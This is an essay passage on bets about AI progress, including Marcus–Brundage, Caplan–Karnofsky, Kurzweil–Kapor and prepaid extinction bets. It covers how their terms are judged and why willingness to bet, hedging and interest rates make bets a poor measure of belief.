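On 30 December 2024, Marcus made his own bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They wanted the terms to test whether AI had become general. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and they did not want the bet to depend on advances in hardware.

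| Task, shortened | Wording that the judges must interpret |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | "know when to laugh" |
| Answer questions about a new novel | "reliably" |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | "engaging", and as good as the New York Times |
| Learn a new video game within hours | "almost any" |
| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | "cogent, persuasive" |
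| Write more than 10,000 lines of code | "bug-free" |
| Write books, both fiction and non-fiction | "Pulitzer-caliber" |
| Write screenplays | "Oscar-caliber" |
| Make scientific discoveries | "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | "arbitrary" |

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. To break even on average, Brundage needs a 20,000/22,000 chance of winning, or about 91%. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. If they were right, his expected loss was about $16,300.

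Both men also pledged to give away their own stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. If Brundage would have donated the money anyway, he has much less at stake, though his break-even probability is still 91%. Suppose he thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. In his view, losing would then do as much harm as taking $4,000 from his own charity, and winning would do as much good as giving it $400.

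A panel that both men accept will decide the result. The judges can consult anyone and take months. They must decide whether each task was feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. AI can therefore pass a task that nobody has tried, if the judges think it would have succeeded. A single system does not have to do all ten tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The panel will also decide how much tailoring to allow.

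The outcome depends heavily on the hardest wording. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so even if it does the seven others, it must also produce the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed this out to Marcus. Prizes are an unreliable standard for judging these tasks. In 2012 the Pulitzer jury for fiction put forward three finalists, and the board gave the award to none of them. Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery lasts, while Marcus and Brundage's panel will have only months.

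The mathematics task was the only one for which the two men later published a test. Daniel Litt, a mathematician, had raised concerns about the original wording, which required AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs into a form a computer can check. A proof in a research paper often relies on dozens of earlier results, and somebody has to convert those too. Litt discussed a narrower version with Ernest Davis, who had first framed the challenge. It uses papers that rely only on results already in the standard computer libraries, or that need no more than a certain number of extra pages of reading. The published terms still give that number as "TBA". AI must convert all 20 such papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics. A system that handled 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time, and a system would need a success rate of about 97% to have an even chance of passing.

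### What AI can do in late 2026

AI has come closest to settling the mathematics task. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes using teams of AI agents to translate research mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. One 145-page paper took about 36 hours. *Paper2Lean* (2026) presents a team of AI agents that builds a Lean project from a paper's PDF. The agents were tested on 20 papers, as many as the bet requires, but all were about mathematical optimization, and the bet calls for papers from different areas.

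The narrower wording removes much of the remaining difficulty. In *AutoformBench*, Cabannes (2026) gave leading models 341 tasks from advanced mathematics and found that success depended mainly on whether a model could build definitions and intermediate results missing from the library. Papers that need much of this work would not qualify for Marcus and Brundage's test. The judges would still have to check that each translated theorem means what the paper says, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the translated statement. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a large collection of AI translations, carries a warning that people still need to verify this. AI can probably already pass this task if the panel chooses papers from areas that the libraries cover well.

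AI easily meets the length requirement for code. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, though not perfectly. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on easily checked programming jobs that take people years, and 90% of the time on those that take hours or days. If the judges take "reliably" and "bug-free" literally, AI probably fails, as most human programmers would.

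AI can also learn some video games. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and that a newer Anthropic model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. But both games are decades old, and there are many guides to them online. To meet the bet's terms, an AI must learn the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.

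For the films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs, the main uncertainty is how to judge errors. Current models accept long books and videos as input and write briefs and obituaries on request. But they sometimes invent a plot point, a fact or a court case, and the terms do not set an acceptable error rate. The same model could pass all four tasks or fail them all, depending on whether the panel tolerates an occasional mistake.

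Discoveries are now harder to judge than they seemed in 2024. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Armstrong mentions another OpenAI result, a solution to a version of the equations of fluid flow that starts out smooth and then breaks down. Results like these may well be important enough to satisfy the judges. But the bet asks for "Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges will have to decide whether mathematics counts as science.

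Brundage seems most likely to lose on the book and screenplay tasks. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence still described AI agents' writing as poor, though it was referring to research papers. If AI fails both tasks, Brundage needs it to succeed at all eight others, including the discoveries and the bug-free code. The 22,000 dollars could then depend on how the judges interpret one or two words.

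### One number and an interested judge

Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, made a bet that depends on one quantity instead of ten tasks, with Caplan as the judge. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the world economy, for better or worse, while Caplan expects it to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it "plausible" that, in at least one year up to the end of 2044, the world's real output was at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six.

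Output has to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, close to the recent pace, it would grow to only 1.8 times its starting level. If growth stayed at 3% until 2034, it would then have to average about 11.5% for the next ten years. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost this bet in every earlier 20-year period, so ordinary fluctuations are unlikely to decide it, but a war or a pandemic could. The terms do not mention AI, so Karnofsky would win if a disaster unrelated to AI halved world output.

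Caplan has to judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". If autonomous AI systems were building large amounts of equipment in space and official statistics left it out, he would try to count it. This keeps the bet close to what Karnofsky has in mind but gives Caplan a lot of discretion. Even ordinary statistics are open to dispute, because an error of half a percentage point a year in measured growth adds up to about 10% over 20 years, enough to turn 3.7 times the 2024 level into 4.1.

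The word "plausible" partly makes up for Caplan's interest in the result. Karnofsky only needs to show that output plausibly quadrupled, not that it probably did. If Caplan thought there was a 30% chance that the true figure was above four, he might well have to concede. His reputation for betting honestly also gives him a reason to judge fairly, though his long winning record gives him a reason not to concede. Caplan writes that he is humbled by Karnofsky's trust. The arrangement takes little effort, but few people who argue about AI in public trust an opponent that much.

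### A Turing test with written rules

Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor tried to rely on procedure instead of trust to decide their Long Bets wager on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. Turing didn't specify how long the conversations should last or who should judge them.

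Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, fills in many of these details. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they choose, will sit on a committee with a third member who can represent the middle ground. The committee picks three judges and three people, called foils, whom the judges do not know. Each judge then chats with the computer and each of the foils for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

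- At least two of the three judges say it is human.
- The judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The second condition, on ranking, is surprisingly hard to meet. If the computer were so good that the judges could only rank the candidates at random, it would still meet the condition only 56% of the time, because two of the foils would often rank higher by luck.

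The rules require at least three trials in a session, each with its own interviews and votes, but do not set how many the computer must pass. If the trials are independent and the same perfect imitator has a 56% chance of meeting the ranking condition in each, it would meet the condition at least once in three trials 92% of the time, but in all three only 18% of the time. The committee can decide how many passes are required, but its choice could determine who wins the bet.

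The rules also allow early tests, within limits. Kurzweil can ask for a test before 2029 if he raises the money for it, but the Long Now Foundation does not have to hold more than two early sessions. When promoters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman said in 2014 that it had passed a Turing test, Kurzweil published a conversation with it and concluded that it fell short, even though a pass would have helped his side (*How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014). He expected many more dubious claims. By October 2025, forecasters on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass the Kurzweil-Kapor version in time.

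### Drafting terms that prevent disputes

Before signing, each bettor can describe the future they expect and check who would win the bet in it. Ellen would have lost his bet in his most plausible crash scenario, in which investment dried up but customers kept paying. This check takes minutes, but it may reopen weeks of negotiation or show that there is no bet to make. Bettors can also test the criteria on the past, as Karnofsky did with earlier 20-year periods, or on current AI systems. A trial run with Imagen, which Google had already announced, could have shown Alexander and Vitor that some models refuse to draw people.

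Thresholds that move with events stay relevant for longer than fixed ones. If Ellen and Abramovitch had defined a crash as quarterly revenue falling by half from its previous peak, a collapse in late 2026 would still have counted. But such a fall is more likely than a return to revenues below those of early 2025, so Abramovitch would presumably have offered shorter odds.

Writing the test prompts at the last moment addresses Marcus's worry that developers would train on published ones. Alexander and Vitor could have published five examples in 2022 and asked Gwern to write five new prompts of similar difficulty on the final day. The loser could still have complained that the new prompts were easier or harder than the examples.

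A bet that relies on judgment needs a named judge and substitutes from the start. Caplan named three. If he or Karnofsky dies before the bet is decided, nobody pays, but a substitute still declares a winner. Having several judges reduces the influence of one person's quirks, provided the terms say how many must agree. Surge's raters split evenly on the llama, and a rule requiring a simple majority would have settled that picture. But panels take a lot of people's time. Three trials of the Kurzweil-Kapor test would take 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the foils'. At 50 dollars an hour, that time would cost 6,300 dollars for a bet with 20,000 dollars at stake.

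Long bets also need a rule for when their terms can change. Kurzweil and Kapor can amend the terms of their bet only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. This lets them fix mistakes, but a bettor who is about to lose has a strong incentive to claim that a rule is unfair.

Bettors can also make each ruling matter less by betting on each task separately. Marcus and Brundage could have put a tenth of their stakes on each of the ten tasks, so that a dispute over "Oscar-caliber" would affect 2,200 dollars rather than possibly all 22,000. They would have needed new odds, because someone can be confident that AI will do eight of the tasks without being confident about each one. The panel would also have had to rule on all ten, even if the first eight were easy.

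## Why willingness to bet is a poor measure of belief

Clear terms and a fair judge can settle who won a bet, but they don't show what the two people believed when they signed, which is what many advocates of betting want a bet to reveal. The philosophical version of this idea comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1920s and early 1930s proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the odds they would accept on it.

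Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, describe a method that, unlike an ordinary bet, gives an exact number for a person's degree of belief. The method finds the price at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a contract that pays $100 if, for example, an AI system passes some test. If that price is $60, the person's degree of belief that the system will pass is 60%.

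The method also suggests why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to one company being the first to build AGI, 20% to a rival being first, and 50% to it being one or the other. At those prices, they would pay 60 cents for two one-dollar contracts on the separate companies and sell a combined contract, which pays out in exactly the same cases, for 50 cents. They would lose 10 cents whatever happened. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, works through these prices but concludes that rational people need not value bets in the way the method requires. The price matches the belief only if a person meets several conditions:

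- Each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last.
- A loss does not hurt them more than an equal gain pleases them.
- Nothing else they own gains or loses value with the event.
- A dollar is as useful to them if the event happens as if it doesn't.
- The offer of a bet tells them nothing about the event, and accepting it does not change the event.
- They care about the money and not about the trouble of betting or how it makes them look.

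In a passage that Rabinowicz and Eriksson quote, Ramsey called measuring belief by bets "fundamentally sound" but "necessarily inexact", partly because extra money matters less to people as they get richer, and partly because some people enjoy betting and others dislike it.

### Large stakes and the Kelly fraction

In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli suggested that the value of money grows with its logarithm, so that going from $1,000 to $2,000 is as big an improvement as going from $1 million to $2 million. Suppose Erin values money this way, has $100,000, and thinks an AI system has a 60% chance of passing a test. Someone offers to bet her $50,000 at even odds that it will fail. Erin would gain $10,000 on average, but the expected change in the logarithm of her wealth is

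0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.5) = −0.034,

which is as bad as losing about $3,300 for certain. She should refuse, even though she expects to win.

Erin should accept a smaller bet. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth at even odds, with a probability p of winning, the expected change is

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f = 2p − 1. At 60%, that is a fifth of her wealth, or $20,000. If the stake had to be more than about $39,000, she would do better not to bet at all.

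In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives information about results over a communication channel, and worked out how fast the gambler's money could grow. *Kelly's Problem* calculates that someone who keeps staking a fifth of their money, the Kelly fraction for a 60% chance of winning at even odds, can expect it to grow by about 2% per bet over the long run.

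At other odds, the fraction is (p − q)/(1 − q), where q is the probability implied by the odds. In Karnofsky's bet with Caplan, q is one in six. Someone who gave Karnofsky's side a 25% chance would stake a tenth of their wealth on it, which is $1,000 for a person with $10,000 and $100,000 for a millionaire. The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to confidence unless an onlooker knows how rich the bettor is and how they feel about risk.

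Risk aversion also creates a gap between the prices at which a person will buy and sell. For a contract that pays $50,000 if the system passes, Erin would pay at most about $26,800, but she would want at least $32,800 to sell one. These prices imply probabilities of 54% and 66%, and she would not take either side at any price in between. For a contract that pays $1,000, her limits are about $599 and $601, which imply probabilities very close to her real belief. If this were the only difficulty, researchers could solve it by keeping bets small.

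### Small stakes

Many people refuse small bets too, and a logarithmic value of money can't explain why. To Erin, an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 is worth $4.94, barely less than the average gain of $5. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if people refused such bets only because extra money mattered less to them as they got richer, they would have to be absurdly cautious about larger sums.

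Someone who turns the bet down at every level of wealth must value an extra dollar at least 9% less each time they become $210 richer. After 100 such increases, or $21,000, an extra dollar would be worth less to them than a ten-thousandth of its starting value.

A more plausible explanation is that people dislike losing money more than they like winning it. If a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good, a person needs more than a two-in-three chance of winning to accept even odds. Someone who thinks an AI forecast has a 65% chance of coming true would therefore refuse to bet on it at even odds. Reducing the stake from $100 to $10 would not help, because the loss and the gain shrink by the same proportion.

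### Bets as insurance

The economist Noah Smith showed how little a single bet can reveal by making two offsetting bets. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), Smith describes betting another economist, Brad DeLong, that US inflation would go above 5% by July 2015. DeLong gave him odds of 50 to 1. If Smith won, DeLong would owe him one dinner at a pizzeria in Berkeley and 49 times its cost in cash, according to DeLong's *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!* (2014). Smith then bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay below 5%, and gave him odds of only 25 to 1.

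If inflation went above 5%, Smith would win the value of 50 dinners from DeLong and pay Chovanec the value of 25. If it didn't, he would pay DeLong for one dinner and win one from Chovanec. Someone who knew only about the bet with DeLong would have concluded that Smith put the chance of high inflation above 2%, and someone who knew only about the other would have concluded that he put it below 4%. Neither conclusion would have been justified, because the two bets together could not lose him anything, whatever he believed about inflation. Even the bet with DeLong alone might have been insurance, since inflation reduces the value of money in a bank account.

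People who work at AI companies can have a much larger stake than this in the events they might bet on. Suppose Farah owns shares in her employer and will have $1 million if AI progresses fast over the next five years, but only $200,000 if progress is slow. She gives fast progress a 60% chance. If she values money as Erin does, an extra dollar is worth five times as much to her when progress is slow, so a small bet on fast progress breaks even at an implied probability of

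(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5) = 23%.

At even odds, Farah would rather bet against fast progress, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. Greg, an illustrator, is in the opposite position. He will have $100,000 if progress is fast and $300,000 if it is slow. He gives fast progress only a 20% chance, but he would bet on it at any implied probability up to 43%. If the two agreed on a small bet at 35%, each would be betting against the outcome they expect.

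Discussing Smith's post, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who write about AI and rationality, recalled a similar bet by the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hawking bet that black holes, which he had spent years studying, didn't exist. He would be too proud of his work to mind losing if they did exist, and winning would be a small consolation if they didn't.

### Do portfolios reveal more?

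Smith's argument implies that an onlooker would have to know everything a bettor owns to infer the bettor's beliefs from a bet. He ended his post with a tweet by Cowen: "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing". Caplan replied in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can look at a stranger's investments and work out what the stranger thinks about economic policy. Most people also leave their investments alone for years while changing their minds about many things. Caplan thinks people treat their decisions separately, so they may barely consider inflation when choosing investments but will certainly consider it when betting on it.

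Cowen's own habits support Caplan. In his 2009 Marginal Revolution post about the duty to bet, Cowen called people's portfolios "their real bets", but added that he buys and holds diversified investments, which don't necessarily reflect his views on any given day. In July 2013, he explained on the same blog that the portfolio he has in mind includes how people spend their money and time, and even whom they marry. These choices reveal a lot about a person, but nobody could work out from them what probability that person gives to AGI by 2030.

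Cowen's argument about small bets is better. If people leave their investments alone because a wide range of portfolios would suit them about equally well, then adding a $100 bet matters little to them too. They can make it for fun or out of loyalty, like a sports fan backing a team. Tabarrok answered that, in practice, small bets do change what people say. He also pointed out that people usually can't cancel out a bet as Smith did. Tabarrok once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, and no stock's price depends on that.

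In *Some points on betting*, Dourado agrees that bets can express beliefs that portfolios can't. He accepts Cowen's point that people already depend heavily on their own success, so betting on their opinions adds to their risk. But he thinks the prospect of winning should often outweigh this added risk, so a refusal to bet still gives an onlooker some information.

Caplan is right about portfolios, but Smith's logic still applies to anyone who considers their finances as a whole. AI company employees have unusually good reasons to do this, because shares in their employer may be most of what they own, though few seem to. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted that software developers should in theory own fewer technology shares, but that hardly any act on it. Another had considered buying options that would pay out if a new employer's share price fell, but decided against it because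 the employer would find out. If Farah bets $100 on fast progress, she probably expects it. If she bets $50,000 against it, an onlooker should ask whether she is hedging her shares before concluding that she doubts it.

### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome

Small stakes remove the effect of Erin's caution, but not the effect of Farah's shares. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler proved a general result of this kind in their 1988 article *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which compares three ways to find out someone's probability for an event. A researcher can ask what the person would pay for a note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens, or can pay the person according to a scoring rule. The researcher can also offer a choice between a prize if the event happens and a lottery ticket for the same prize, and adjust the ticket's chance of winning until the person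 has no preference.

All three methods work for people who value every dollar equally. For people who are cautious about money but have no other stake in the event, the lottery still works because its only results are prize or no prize, while the note and the scoring rule approach the right answer only as the payments shrink towards zero. For people who are cautious and also have a stake in the event, all three methods can fail.

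Suppose a researcher offers Farah a choice between $1,000 if progress is fast and a lottery ticket with a $1,000 prize. She would accept a ticket with only a 23% chance of winning, because it might pay out when progress is slow and she needs the money more. This is the same misleading number she gave as a bettor, and it would barely change if the prize were one dollar.

The article finds that the results are especially extreme in a market at equilibrium, and Erin's case shows how this can happen. Once she has staked $20,000 at even odds, she will have $120,000 if the AI system passes its test and $80,000 if it fails. An extra dollar now matters 1.5 times as much to her if it fails, which cancels out her belief that it is 1.5 times as likely to pass. If a researcher offered her another small bet, her break-even probability would be 50%. Anyone who can trade freely at a market price will keep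 trading until their break-even odds match the market's, whatever they believe.

The value of a dollar can also depend on the outcome for reasons other than how rich the bettor is. For example, advanced AI might make many goods very cheap. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Kadane argued in 1990 that, because of this, even a perfectly consistent person's fair odds need not be their degrees of belief. Three people can have different beliefs about AI and the same odds:

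| | Probability of fast progress | Value of a dollar if fast | Value of a dollar if slow | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ivan | 2/3 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Jo | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

All three would accept and refuse the same small bets on fast progress, because the odds each person will accept depend only on their probability multiplied by the value of money. An onlooker therefore could not tell them apart by offering more of these bets.

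The odds a person will accept also depend on what the winner receives. Suppose Hana bets on fast progress using shares in a chip company that will be worth $300 each if progress is fast and $100 if it is slow. Her break-even probability rises from 50% in dollars to 75% in shares, because a share is worth more in the outcome she is betting on. Her bets are consistent in both currencies, and someone who saw only those bets could not tell which number to treat as her belief. Human extinction is the extreme case, because money would then be worth nothing to anyone.

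### Suspicion of the other side

Offering someone a bet can change the belief a researcher wants to measure. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field by putting a charge in it, which disturbs the field.

Suppose Erin gives an AI system a 60% chance of passing a test, and a stranger offers her even odds that it will fail. If one in five people who make such offers already know the result, and the rest choose a side at random, then 60% of all those making offers would bet on failure if the system were going to fail, and 40% would if it were going to pass. Erin should therefore lower her probability to 50%. If the stranger had offered to bet on a pass, she should have raised it to 69%. So she can't expect to profit by betting on a pass at odds that imply more than a 50% chance of one, or against a pass at odds that imply less than a 69% chance. As Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out,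 there may be no odds at which someone in this position would take either side.

The philosophers Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argue that in examples like Erin's, the odds do match the bettor's belief after the offer, which is the belief that guides what the bettor does. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the offer was meant to find out what the bettor believed before it.

They also describe a bookmaker who asks people to agree to a bet before telling them which side they will get. The offer gives people no reason to change their probability, but they should still refuse, because the bookmaker may know more than they do. Tabarrok advises forecasters to accept either side of a bet at their own odds, which has the same problem if a better-informed opponent chooses the side.

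Accepting a bet can also change the outcome. Schwarz is confident that he won't buy any bets today, but he wouldn't pay even ten pence for a contract that pays a pound if he is right, because buying it would prove him wrong. An engineer who bet that their company would release a model by March could work harder to meet that date.

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that suspicion can prevent betting altogether. Their no-trade theorem applies to rational people who start with the same beliefs and have already shared out their risks as well as they can. If each knows that the others are rational, new private information gives them no reason to bet with each other.

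Suppose Ana and Ben each receive a secret number from 1 to 10 and can bet $100 on whose is higher if both agree. With a 6, Ana is more likely to be ahead than behind. But if Ben agrees only when he has at least a 6, she can't win. She needs an 8 to break even against the numbers Ben would bet on. Ben can work this out too, so he needs a 9. Ana then needs a 10, as does Ben, and they bet only when they would tie. If Ana has a 9, she can believe there is an 80% chance that her number is higher and still be right to refuse.

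People do bet on AI, so real bettors must break at least one of the theorem's assumptions. Christiano and Yudkowsky had very different general views of how technology develops, and hours of argument did not bring them to agreement. Other bettors may be overconfident, want insurance or enjoy the contest. The theorem is more useful as a warning against treating a refusal to bet as a lack of belief, because people can turn down a bet when they think the other person may know something they don't.

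Some employees at AI companies see how an unreleased model performs weeks or months before outsiders do. An outsider who gets an eager offer to bet on the next benchmark result should therefore wonder whether the other person might have inside information. Insiders have much less of an advantage on whether AI will transform the economy by 2040. Suspicion therefore deters people most from short-term bets with precise terms, which are also the easiest to settle. Employees may have to refuse such bets because accepting could reveal confidential results. Inside information causes the same suspicion on prediction markets, where the concern is insider trading.

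Under LessWrong's betting norm, people should generally accept a proposed bet or change their beliefs until it no longer looks profitable, with exceptions such as doubt about whether the other side will pay. Someone who follows this norm and refuses a bet may have sincerely believed their claim until the bet was offered.

### Reputation and publicity

A public bet can cost much more than the stake. Suppose a commentator bets $1,000 at even odds, and losing would also cost them $5,000 in speaking fees. They would need an 86% chance of winning to break even. A less well-known writer making the same bet might get attention worth $500 whether they win or lose, so they would need only a 25% chance. If the writer accepted the bet and the commentator declined, an onlooker might conclude that the writer was more confident, even if the reverse were true.

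Smith took the high-inflation side of his pizza bet largely to publicize the fact that inflation was low, and also because he wanted an excuse to go to the pizzeria. He made the opposite bet with Chovanec so that he could write about both bets.

Caplan has tried to make losing less embarrassing. In a follow-up on Bet On It, he quotes his "Bettor's Oath", a promise not to shame an opponent who loses, because someone who bets and loses deserves more respect than people who only talk. This helps if the embarrassment comes mainly from the opponent, but less if thousands of strangers are watching, because they haven't taken the oath.

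### People who decline on principle

In Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically*, Caplan writes that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. On Econlib in December 2024, the economist Scott Sumner gave different reasons for his own refusals. He wrote that small wins would not change his life, he would feel bad about taking $50 from a friend, and strangers might not pay. If he bet publicly, hostile readers would demand more bets and taunt him when he refused. Larger bets would risk money he shares with his wife.

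Sumner had a good opportunity to bet shortly before he wrote this. He gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election, while he recalled the betting markets giving Trump 60% to 65%. At a price halfway between those figures, the Kelly fraction is a third of a person's wealth. Sumner bet nothing. He may have been less sure of his 75% than he sounded, but other reasons are enough to explain why he didn't bet. The winnings from a small bet did not seem worth the trouble of opening an account, and a large bet would have risked money he shares with his wife.

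Sumner also objects to what he calls the "cult of prediction". He thinks nobody can reliably forecast asset prices or the business cycle, and that betting encourages people to judge economists by their forecasts when their real subject is policy. Some disputes about AI are also about policy. Two people who both put the chance of an AI disaster at 5% have nothing to bet on, even if they disagree completely about whether that risk justifies strict regulation.

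One of Sumner's readers, Don Geddis, accepted nearly all of his objections but still recommended small private bets between friends. Friends usually pay, nobody else has to see the result, and in agreeing on terms they often find that they did not really disagree. Such bets may well help the people who make them, but the public can't use them to decide whom to believe.

How much an onlooker can learn from a refusal to bet depends on how often the person accepts. Suppose someone accepts 90% of the bets they are offered on claims they believe and 30% on claims they don't. An onlooker who thought a claim was 50% likely to be insincere should raise that to about 88% after a refusal. If the person turns down every bet, as Cowen thinks a busy blogger may, the onlooker should stay at 50%.

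## Bets on human extinction

Someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone loses money on an ordinary bet if humanity survives and gains nothing if it doesn't, because nobody will be left to pay or be paid. They should refuse the bet at any odds, even if they are 99% sure of extinction, so onlookers can't infer from a refusal how confident they are.

The usual remedy is for the optimist to pay first. The pessimist can spend the money before the predicted extinction, and repays a larger sum if people are still alive on an agreed date. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, calls this arrangement easy. It gives the pessimist something to gain, but it also turns the bet into a loan, so it is hard to infer anyone's beliefs from the terms.

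### Three prepaid bets

In January 2017, Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which cover only AI. Caplan would have been happy to bet on extinction from any cause, since he couldn't collect after a nuclear war either.

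Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. This gave him the half-joking idea that by making the bet, he might use Caplan's winning streak to keep the world in existence. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily mean he held a strong view about the date.

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has made larger bets of this kind. For almost a year he had offered on X to bet up to 250,000 dollars, but had found only one taker, for about 30 dollars. Then, in June 2024, Vasco Grilo announced in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) that they had made a bet for 10,000 euros, which Grilo had already paid to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will owe 20,000 euros, adjusted for US inflation. Colbourn thought AGI was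 at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in disaster. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year and wanted to raise more money for animal welfare.

In April 2026 Colbourn also bet with Caplan, who paid him 250 dollars. Caplan has so far found only these two people willing to bet with him on the end of the world.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if people survive, before inflation | Time to repayment | Interest above inflation |
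|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% a year |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | about 21% a year |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | 3.7 years | about 21% a year |

### A loan that falls due if the world survives

The last column of the table treats each bet as a loan. If the pessimist receives one dollar and repays m dollars after T years, the yearly interest rate is

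m^(1/T) − 1.

iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* works through the case of 100 dollars now for 200 dollars in ten years, which is a loan at 7.18% with all the interest due at the end. The economist Scott Sumner made the same point under Caplan's 2017 post when he asked whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. A bank can't collect after an extinction any more than Caplan can, so an ordinary loan already includes the clause that is supposed to make the bet special.

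Caplan accepts much of this. He regards his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without the bet.

The total repayment on such a loan can be a misleading guide to its price. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, Bruce (2025) describes donating 5,000 dollars to PauseAI US in return for a promise of 7,500 dollars from Colbourn, adjusted for inflation. Colbourn had to pay 3,125 dollars of this in July 2026 and owes the rest in January 2028, if more than a billion people are alive on each date. The total is less than double the donation, but the interest still comes to roughly 20% a year because of the early instalment.

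### The break-even probability

If interest didn't matter, doubling the money would imply a 50% chance of extinction. To allow for interest, suppose that a dollar today is worth as much to someone as (1 + r)^T dollars that they can be sure of using in T years. The rate r might be what an optimist's savings earn or what a pessimist pays to borrow. If e is the chance of extinction, the pessimist repays m dollars with probability 1 − e, and the deal breaks even when

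(1 − e) × m = (1 + r)^T,

which gives

e = 1 − (1 + r)^T / m.

An optimist should accept if their own probability of extinction is below this figure, and a pessimist should accept if theirs is above it. The answer depends heavily on r:

| Yearly rate above inflation | Break-even for the 2017 bet | Break-even for the 2024 and 2026 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
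| 10% | none | 29% |
| 15% | none | 16% |
| 20% | none | 2% |

"None" means that the optimist should refuse the bet even if certain that the world will survive, because the money would grow faster elsewhere. The pessimist should accept it even if also certain that the world will survive, because the bet is such a cheap loan.

The two sides can also face different interest rates. Suppose Caplan could earn 5% on his money and Colbourn would have to pay 15% to borrow elsewhere. Caplan should accept the 2026 terms if he thinks extinction is less than 40% likely, and Colbourn should accept them if he thinks it is more than 16% likely. If both put it at 30%, each could expect to gain from the bet without disagreeing about AI.

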